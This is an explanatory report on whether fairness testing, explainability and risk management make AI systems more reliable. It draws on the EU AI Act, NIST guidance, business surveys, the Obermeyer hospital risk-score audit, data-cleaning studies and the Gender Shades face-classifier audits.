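# Effects of fairness testing, explainability and risk management on AI system reliability

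## The claim that responsible-AI practices make systems more reliable

"Responsible AI" is a loose name for what organisations do to keep AI systems from harming people. Nearly every version includes three practices. Fairness testing compares a system's outputs or error rates between groups of people, such as men and women. Explainability work tries to show which inputs led a system to its output. Risk management is a repeated cycle of identifying, measuring, reducing and monitoring possible failures, with named people responsible.

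People usually defend these practices on ethical or legal grounds: they guard against discrimination and against decisions that nobody can contest. But lawmakers, standards bodies and companies often go further and argue that the same practices make AI systems work better. That is a claim about engineering, and it has three separate parts:

- Comparing errors between groups exposes bad data and bad labels, and repairing those improves the system.
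- Seeing what drives an output lets developers and users catch mistakes that a bare accuracy figure hides.
- An organisation that looks for failures on a schedule ends up with fewer of them.

Fairness testing, explainability or risk management could make AI systems more reliable even if the other two did not, so evidence that fairness testing improves reliability does not show that explanations do.

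### Reliability, robustness and data quality

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the usual definitions from international standards. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Put simply, reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job correctly in real use. Dependability means the same thing. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in development. Data quality is how accurate, complete, representative and fit for purpose the data and labels are. Validation means testing whether a system works for its intended use, ideally on new data from the place where it is used.

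A system can have one of these properties without the others. A model that reads scans correctly for years in the hospital that built it is reliable there, but it may still fail on another manufacturer's scanner. A model that is right 60% of the time in every hospital is very robust but too inaccurate for doctors to depend on. Data quality can improve without changing performance, for instance when a team corrects a field that the model barely uses. Data can also be complete and accurate but unsuitable for the task, as when arrest records are used to measure crime. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. Anyone who reports that a practice made a system "better" therefore needs to say which property changed.

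### Counting errors

Most fairness tests start from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a system's decisions by what the system decided and what was true. For a model that flags patients for a follow-up scan, it looks like this:

| | Model flags the patient | Model does not flag the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Patient does not have it | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

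Four rates follow from the four counts:

- Selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all patients whom the model flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of ill patients whom the model misses.
- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of flagged patients who turn out to be healthy.

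Here is an invented clinic with two groups of patients. The groups differ in their base rate, the share who truly have the disease.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 40% | 10% |
| True positives | 320 | 80 |
| False negatives | 80 | 20 |
| False positives | 60 | 90 |
| True negatives | 540 | 810 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 17% |
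| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 16% | 53% |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 89% |

The model scores the same for both groups on two of the measures, but more than half of its flags are false alarms among younger patients, compared with about one in six among older patients. This gap comes from the groups' different base rates, not from an error in the code. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise all of these error rates at once.

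Now suppose the clinic decides that fairness requires equal selection rates and applies a bias correction, which is a change to data, training or decision thresholds meant to shrink a measured gap between groups. It lowers the threshold for younger patients until the model flags 38% of them too. Only 100 of the 1,000 younger patients are ill, so at least 280 of the 380 flags must be wrong. Closing the gap therefore reduces the share of correct decisions from 89% to 72% at best.

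Equal selection rates make more sense than this example suggests when people distrust the labels themselves. The same test could also have pointed to a fault in the data. For example, if the model had missed half of the ill younger patients because its training data included very few of them, better data could have reduced those errors without making predictions worse for anyone else. A gap between groups is a reason to investigate, because the right repair depends on the cause, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell whether that cause is a defect.

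### Calibration and changing conditions

Many models output a probability, and someone else chooses the threshold for acting on it. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk have the disease. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the invented clinic, 500 of 2,000 patients are ill, so a model that gave every patient a 25% risk would be calibrated overall but useless for telling who is ill. Checking the groups separately would reveal the problem, since the true rates are 40% and 10%. Here the same calculation tests both fairness and reliability, which is probably the best simple argument for the first part of the claim.

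Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model is later applied to. The clinic's table also illustrates this if its two columns stand for two hospitals instead of two age groups. In the first hospital, where the developer builds the model, one in six flags is a false alarm. In the second hospital, where the disease is rarer, more than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the false positive and false negative rates are the same.

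Those rates often change too. A common reason is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. If most ill patients in the training data came from one specialist clinic, a model may learn to recognise that clinic's letterhead. A model that does so will score very well on held-back records from the same source.

### Two kinds of explanation

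Explanations are meant to expose a model's shortcuts. One way to get an explanation is to use an interpretable model, whose structure lets a person see how each input affects the output. The simplest example is a points score, which assigns points for inputs such as age and blood pressure and adds them into a total that anyone can recompute. If the score gives points for a shortcut such as a document's letterhead, a reader will see it.

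A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone runs after training, on a model too complex to read. Such a method might blank out parts of an image one at a time, record how much the output changes, and draw a heat map of the parts that mattered. The heat map is a second model's account of the first, and it can be wrong while the prediction is right, or look sensible while the prediction is wrong. An interpretable model has no such gap between the account and the mechanism, though its developer may pay for that in accuracy. NIST lists predictive accuracy against interpretability among the trade-offs an organisation may face. (NIST's own vocabulary differs slightly: there, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns what the output means to its user.)

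### Where law and standards put these practices

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and systems that serve as safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use data from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets beforehand; the article specifies no thresholds.

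The European Commission's *Article 10* comes closest in the Act to linking fairness with data quality. It requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, to take measures against those biases, and to identify gaps in the data. It also requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under *Article 13*, which covers transparency, the organisation that uses a system (the deployer) must be able to interpret its output, and the instructions must state the expected accuracy and robustness and, when appropriate, the performance for specific groups. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently over the system's life. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to guard against biased outputs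 feeding back into later inputs.

The EU AI Act sets a separate accuracy requirement in Article 15, which would be redundant if fairness work could be relied on to make systems accurate. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to balance them, which makes sense only if they can conflict.

None of the four articles binds providers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were late. A model on the market before its date can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly.

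What does apply in December 2026 is a different set of rules. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable:

- The general provisions and most of the bans on particular uses have applied since February 2025.
- The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks, a form of risk management that aims at large-scale harm more than at consistent performance.
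- The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. From that day, according to the European Commission, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must put machine-readable marks on generated content.
- Bans on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

The European Union's amending law lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission beyond high-risk systems. Companies can already use this permission, but the duty to look for bias starts a year or more later. Nobody can yet compare the reliability of European systems before and after the high-risk duties, so the evidence has to come from organisations that adopted the practices for other reasons.

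The main reference in the United States is NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and the possible harms), measure, and manage. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

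NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and presents "valid and reliable" as the base for most of the others, including fairness and explainability. The commercial claim is nearly the reverse, that fairness and explainability support reliability. The framework's wording is also stricter for reliability than for fairness. Measure 2.5 calls for a system "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", whereas Measure 2.11 calls only for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An organisation could satisfy Measure 2.11 by recording a large fairness gap without reducing it.

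According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. NIST also says that developers can debug and monitor an explainable system more easily. This seems a sound argument that transparency and explainability make faults easier to find, but it gives no reason to expect that a system with an explanation attached has fewer faults.

### How a practice could help, or fail to

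A fairness test, an explanation or a risk register can improve a system's reliability only if people act on it, because none of them changes the model's output by itself.

Responsible-AI practices can improve reliability most directly by finding faults. A comparison between groups, a readable model or a scheduled review may reveal a mislabelled target, a missing population or a shortcut that the average accuracy concealed. Somebody then has to repair the fault by collecting data, changing the label, retraining or resetting a threshold, and test the result on fresh cases. A practice can prompt that work by assigning someone to fix the fault by a deadline. Where repair is impossible or too expensive, the practice can still stop a deployment or confine it to conditions in which the system works. Under NIST's item Manage 1.1, an organization decides whether the system achieves its purpose and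 whether deployment should proceed. Cancelling a system does not make it more reliable, but it may make the decisions that people would have based on it more reliable.

How much credit the practice deserves at each step depends on what would have happened without it. If a routine accuracy check at the new hospital would have found the same shortcut a week later, the explanation saved a week. If only the comparison between groups could have revealed the fault, that comparison deserves most of the credit. Case reports seldom settle this, because they record which method found the fault, and whether another method would have found it is a guess.

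Responsible-AI practices can also make predictions worse, as they did for the younger patients when the clinic forced the selection rates together, and as they may when a team replaces an accurate complex model with a simpler one it can interpret. They can give false reassurance too. A doctor may accept a wrong reading because the heat map looks plausible, and managers may stop checking a model once it passes an audit, even if the auditor tested it on last year's data. The most common failure may well be that staff fill in the forms but don't change the model. An observer who counts policies and committees will then record progress even though the model makes as many errors as before.

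### What the business surveys measured

In September 2026, *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026) presented the boldest commercial version of the claim. It reported a survey from SAS, which sells data and AI software, with research by the market analysts IDC. Organisations that applied trustworthy-AI practices were 15 times as likely as the "laggards" to report strong or high returns on their AI projects (62% against 4%). They also reported gains 1.85 times greater across 13 business outcomes, including revenue growth, cost savings and customer experience.

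The figure of 15 is so high largely because only 4% of the laggards reported strong returns. Comparing the shares that did not report them, 96% of the laggards and 38% of the leaders, gives a ratio of about 2.5. The comparison also sets a top group that Gibson calls comparatively small against the bottom group and leaves out the firms in between. The figure does not show a surge since the year before, because the 2025 headline used a different measure. SAS announced that edition, which it had commissioned from IDC, with the headline that organisations prioritising trustworthy AI were 60% more likely to double their returns.

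A survey of the credit industry found a smaller gap in the same direction. TechInformed's *Credit firms with more AI governance report higher impact* describes research by the Global Institute of Credit Professionals, a professional body owned by the training company Fitch Learning. The institute counted how many governance factors each organisation had, covering accountability, oversight and checks on models. Among organisations with eight or nine factors, 67% reported high impact from AI, compared with 23% of those with none or one.

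Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) surveyed 360 respondents and also linked regular audits to triple the chance of high value from generative AI, though it noted that some governance practices only reduce risk and support compliance. EY (2025) found that UK respondents with an AI oversight committee reported 35% more revenue growth.

Many surveys have found an association between governance and success, and their agreement is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the association does not establish that governance made the systems more reliable.

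The first problem is that managers reported returns, impact or value, not error rates. A system can earn money while it makes mistakes, particularly when customers or patients bear the consequences. The same respondent typically rates both the practices and the results, so a generally optimistic manager raises both scores. In Gibson's article, Bryan Harris, the chief technology officer of SAS, did cite an error rate above 25% for leading AI agents on complex tasks, but he was describing agents in general, not comparing well-governed firms with others.

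The survey's findings on overrides have a similar limit. Users most often overrode an AI recommendation because it came without an explanation, whether or not they thought it was correct. Explanations might well reduce overrides, but that would make things worse when the recommendation was wrong.

Sponsorship is a milder problem. SAS sells to the market that its survey describes, and Fitch Learning benefits commercially when credit professionals want training. The numbers may still be accurate, but a party with a stake in the results chose the questions, the cut-off between leaders and laggards, and the headline comparison.

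Confounding weakens the claim most, because a third factor that affects both the practice and the outcome can create a misleading association between them. A rich firm with skilled engineers and clean data can afford an oversight committee and will probably also build better models. In the credit survey, one possible confounder is organisational change. High-impact organisations had made about 2.6 changes to jobs, workflows, hiring or skills on average, and low-impact ones just over one. Another is depth of AI use. In a Grant Thornton survey that Monitor Daily covered, 58% of companies with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, against 15% of those still running pilots. The firm's own spokesman described governance as "correlated" with better outcomes. Causation may also run the other way, since a successful project attracts the money and attention that governance needs.

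The SAS index is also hard to use as evidence about reliability because it counts data quality among the trustworthy practices. If good data produced the good returns, those returns would still be associated with the whole set of practices, including fairness policies.

### Evidence that would count

Any useful study has to measure errors in realistic conditions. NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and for results broken down by segment where that helps.

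Controlled experiments provide the strongest evidence. Researchers can train the same model on the same data with and without a bias correction, then test both versions on cases from a new location. They can also randomly assign doctors to see a prediction with or without its explanation, then count the wrong diagnoses. Because only the practice differs, researchers can attribute a difference in results to it. But these experiments don't fully reproduce working conditions. A doctor in a study, with no patients waiting, may take more time to read explanations than one on a night shift.

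The next kind of evidence is measurements taken before and after a repair in a working system. They show that errors fell in real use, but they are weaker evidence of why, since teams tend to change several things together. Comparing the results with those of a system that nobody repaired makes the evidence much stronger.

Comparisons of recorded failures, such as recalls or crashes, between systems with more and less oversight rank below that as evidence. They use real outcomes, but confounding is again a problem, and closer oversight can also raise the number of known failures because more people are looking for them.

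Audits and incident investigations can prove that a fault existed and show in detail how someone found it. On their own, they don't show whether anyone fixed it, and they over-represent dramatic cases.

Surveys of managers are the weakest evidence that responsible-AI practices make systems more reliable. They would be stronger evidence if the firms shared their error counts from before and after they adopted a practice.

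## How a fairness audit exposed a hospital score's wrong target

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial risk scores to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

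Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used of these scores. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial system's outputs. This team also had the score's inputs, the patients' medical records and the quantity the developer had trained the score to predict, so it could trace a gap between groups to its cause.

### Equal on cost, unequal on illness

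The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, using a year of insurance claims that included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward every patient above the 97th percentile and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Cost was a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the need for care. The choice seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally receive more care, insurers already hold the cost data, and saving money is one of the programmes' aims. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten leading scores by how well they predicted cost.

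Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They compared the costs and health of patients with the same score in the year the score was meant to predict.

The score was well calibrated on cost for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

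The score did badly on health. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses probably understates illness in people who see doctors less often.

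Both results can be true because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. At a given number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to have the same costs. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper points to other barriers, such as transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would have reproduced the spending gap more closely.

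### Label choice with six patients

Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $1,500 per condition on patients in group B. Suppose also that a model predicts every patient's cost perfectly and that the programme has two places.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
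| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| B1 | 5 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| B2 | 4 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| B3 | 3 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

The two groups are equally ill. If the programme ranks patients by predicted cost, both places go to group A, and A2 gets a place ahead of B1, who is sicker. If it ranks them by number of conditions, the places go to A1 and B1. Patients A3 and B2 both score $6,000, but B2 has four conditions and A3 has three. The researchers found the same pattern at the hospital.

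The cost model in this example makes no errors, so it would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. Such a test compares predictions with the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, so it can't show that the label is the wrong target.

### Which comparison found the fault

Some fairness tests would also have missed the problem. Comparing cost errors between Black and white patients would have shown almost no difference. Comparing selection rates would have suggested that the score favored Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Their selection rate should have been even higher, because they had 1.90 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.20 for white patients.

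The audit found the problem by comparing the health of racial groups at equal scores. This required each patient's race, which the score did not use, and data on illness, which the score's label did not include. Hospitals hold both in their records. The developer later repeated the analysis on its national data, so it evidently had enough information to run the check itself.

The fairness audit deserves much of the credit for the diagnosis, though a careful check of the target might have found the fault without comparing racial groups. A developer who tested the score against illness would have seen that it missed some very ill patients. But every risk score misses some, and cost and illness are correlated closely enough across the whole population that the misses could have passed for ordinary error. The comparison by race showed that the misses followed a pattern, and examining that pattern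 led to the label.

### What another target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues examined how much the choice of target mattered by training three new models on two-thirds of their data and testing them on the remaining third. The models used the same inputs and method but predicted different targets. The table shows the share of all costs and illness that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

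| Model's target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

With the same number of places, the model that predicted chronic conditions captured about 41% more of the illness than the model that predicted total cost. It captured roughly a quarter less of the total costs but almost as much of the avoidable costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper on the case, describes the change of target as improving both accuracy and equity.

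This is the study's best evidence that the repair made predictions more useful. It doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness, but it does assume that chronic conditions reflect need better than cost does. A model usually does best on the quantity it was trained to predict, so part of the 41% is to be expected. The stable figure for avoidable costs is more reassuring, because neither model was trained to predict them.

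A better-known figure from the paper comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This required data on each patient's actual health, which isn't available to any model in advance, so 46.5% is a measure of the gap rather than a forecast of what a new score would achieve.

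Doctors did little to correct the score. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

The developer ran its own, much larger test on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this version and describes a rollout as a goal for a future round of development.

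### The score and its rivals since 2019

The paper did not name the product. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, and reported that two New York State officials had written to UnitedHealth about it. The officials told the company to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Neither the paper nor the letter shows that a corrected score was used in patient care.

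Hospitals used the score to decide who got extra nursing, and for that use it had a real defect that better cost forecasts would not have fixed. In NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model predicted cost very well, "which is what it was designed to do". This is a serious objection to calling the case a reliability failure, because if the score was meant to forecast bills, it was reliable all along and the audit merely proposed a different job for it. But Obermeyer and colleagues give the score's stated goal as predicting complex health needs.

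The researchers offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by the NIHCM Foundation, which funded the original study. Other users and vendors checked their own methods. Milliman, which sells a competing family of scores, applied the same definition of bias to two of its models on Medicare data and found no sign of bias. A vendor's test of its own product calls for some caution, but there is no reason to assume every risk score has the same fault.

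Vanderbilt University Medical Center's check was less informative. Its programme looked for patients with recent heavy hospital use, and *Screening for the high-need population* compared the centre's records with a state-wide feed of admissions. The centre's records identified high-need patients about equally well across racial groups, which is good evidence that the centre was not missing admissions to other hospitals. But both sources count hospital use, so the comparison could not reveal patients who were ill and stayed away.

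Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. They also question the assumption, which the 2019 audit left in place, that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. A patient on a ventilator, for example, has great needs but can gain little from a care coordinator's phone call.

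The study covered 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by predicted risk of acute care, and another switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. After the switch, the second group had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the first, after adjustment for earlier differences between the groups.

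The result is promising, but several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme, and managers chose which clinics would switch. The size of the effect is also odd. Only 31% of patients took part, and among them the reduction was 208.4 visits. If everyone else was unaffected, the average across all patients should have been about 64 fewer visits, so something other than the new ranking may have contributed. The new target still measures hospital use rather than illness.

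*Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* reports that case management in a Medicare programme reduced payments and unplanned hospital events only among high-risk patients with high predicted benefit.

### Testing the data before training

The hospital audit began with a finished score. It would be cheaper to find such problems in the data before anyone trains a model. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, examined whether bias in training data predicts bias in the trained model. One of their two measures was the statistical parity difference:

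P(Y = 1 | D = 0) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1)

Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, and D is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the privileged one. Y is the recorded label in the data test and the model's prediction in the model test. The second measure divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them. The researchers ran 1,600 evaluations with four types of model on five public data sets to see whether models trained on samples with larger gaps had larger gaps themselves.

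The correlations were often positive on small data sets. When the researchers trained on reduced samples, the correlation reached 0.71 for race in COMPAS, a set of about 6,000 records used to predict reoffending. On a set of about 30,000 bank customers, the four models' correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.05. With full training samples, most correlations on all the data sets were weak or negative.

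Shome and colleagues suggest that models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in it. Sampling may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Large random samples from the same source hardly differ, which leaves little variation to correlate. Also, when a random split puts more of the gap into the training data, less of it remains in the test data, and this alone could push the correlation below zero. The study supports using data tests as a low-effort way to detect changes in which people the data includes, but a clean result can't replace a test of the model.

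This kind of test would also have missed the hospital score's fault, because it relies on the labels being correct. Black patients in the hospital's data had average costs of $8,442, against $7,540 for white patients, so the cost label would have appeared to favour them. Labels based on officials' judgement, as in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud data, pose the same problem.

A data test can help developers choose among candidate targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduced AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the target was total cost. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though differences remained among lower-risk patients. Someone still had to propose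 chronic conditions as a target and have the data for it.

### Adding data for the groups that do worst

When a model performs poorly for a group, the usual advice is to collect more data on that group. Hospitals often can't do this, so they borrow records from places with different patients and working practices. Chest X-ray models also face these differences when used in new hospitals.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly every source reduced accuracy for patients recorded as "Other".

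None of the obvious rules for choosing training data worked reliably. Neither a group's share of the data nor the similarity between the source's patients and the target hospital's had a statistically significant relationship with the model's accuracy for that group. Adding more records from the group did not reliably improve accuracy either.

Some of this volatility is probably noise. About 5% of patients at that hospital were in the "Other" group, so a test sample of 400 would contain around 21 of them, and one changed prediction would move the group's measured accuracy by almost five percentage points. Repeating the test on different splits of the data reduces this noise but does not remove it. The study is stronger evidence that the simple rules are unreliable than that any particular source does harm.

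Accuracy did track the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive and the share that is actually positive. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 4%, at least 6% of its predictions must be wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 94%. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend adding data sources that shrink this difference. But to apply this rule, a developer must train a model with each candidate source and compare its predictions with known outcomes for the group. A developer who can do that can measure accuracy directly.

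They also tried recalibrating each model on 200 further patients, and concluded that combining recalibration with added data gave the best results, including better worst cases. Their figures show better worst cases only for white patients, whose average change with the least helpful source went from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2. For Black patients the loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points, and for the "Other" group from 3.4 to 13.0. Recalibration may have helped the majority but made results worse for small groups because a sample of 200 contains few patients from those groups.

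### Cleaning the data

If poor data caused most gaps between groups, then cleaning it should narrow them. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested this with more than 26,000 model evaluations on five data sets from finance, health care and the census. Automated cleaning was more likely to widen the gaps than to narrow them, and the results depended on the type of error:

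- Records from historically disadvantaged groups had more missing values. Filling these in rarely reduced accuracy but tended to widen gaps by sex, race or age taken singly. For combined groups, such as Black women compared with white men, it tended to narrow them.
- Correcting outliers, meaning unusually high or low values, was very likely to reduce accuracy and usually made little difference to fairness.
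- Correcting suspected label errors improved accuracy in most cases. It tended to narrow the gap in false negative rates between groups but widen the gap in false discovery rates.

The last result means that the same cleaning could help creditworthy applicants whom a bank would have wrongly refused, but also widen the gap between groups in how reliable the bank's approvals are. Nobody has a version of these data sets known to be free of errors, so the researchers could not check whether the software had corrected real mistakes or changed accurate records of unusual people.

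Smaller studies have also found that data preparation can affect accuracy and fairness differently. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes earlier work in which filling in missing values gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deleting the incomplete records. In preliminary tests on two data sets, *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) found that removing duplicates and deliberately corrupted records improved accuracy, and that a separate step, giving some training examples more weight, improved fairness.

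Data-cleaning software checks for values that are missing, unusual or inconsistent with the rest of the data. Even if the costs in the hospital's records had been complete and correct, the score would still have directed extra care to the wrong patients.

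## Group error rates and match thresholds in face recognition

The hospital score went wrong because it was trained to predict the wrong thing. Face analysis software rarely has this problem, because someone can check the answers to most of the questions it is used for, such as whether two photographs show the same person. When it does worse for one group, it has usually been trained to predict the right thing but makes more mistakes for that group.

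### Two audits of gender classifiers

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person as male or female from one photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

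Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. No product's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, while the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Rates for lighter-skinned women (1.7% to 7.1%) and darker-skinned men (0.7% to 12.0%) fell in between. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained some of these differences, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and of good resolution. There, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one in the other three groups.

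In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6% | under 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Face++ | 10% | 2% | 35% | 4% |
| IBM | 12% | 4% | 35% | 17% |
| Amazon | not tested | 9% | not tested | 31% |
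| Kairos | not tested | 7% | not tested | 23% |

Much of the overall improvement came from the group with the highest error rates. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set, and Face++'s error rate for them fell by 30.4 percentage points. That accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.3 points by which its overall error rate fell. The same group accounted for about half of IBM's overall improvement. In one of the older test sets, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so the same improvement for them would have lowered Face++'s overall error rate by just 1.3 points. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate on that test set would have had little reason to reduce errors for this group.

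Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The whole field was improving. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, errors in NIST's face recognition tests have roughly halved every two years. At that pace, an error rate of 35% would have dropped to about 23% in the 15 months between the audits. All three companies audited in 2017 did better than that, and Microsoft and Face++ did far better. This comparison is rough because NIST's tests measure a different task, but together with Amazon's 31% error rate, it suggests that the audit caused a good part of the improvement. Part of the gain may not extend to harder photographs, since both audits used official portraits.

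### From classifying faces to matching them

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, though people often cite it as evidence about face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the US government's large study of group differences, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) strongly recommend distinguishing the two technologies. A gender classifier picks one of two built-in answers. A face recognition algorithm has no built-in information about any particular person. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, the software reports a match.

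One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, for example when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face. A false match lets an impostor in, while a missed match usually means the user has to try again. One-to-many matching searches for an unknown face, the probe, in a gallery of stored photographs. In this kind of search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

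A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's software at its default threshold of 80%, and the software matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement.

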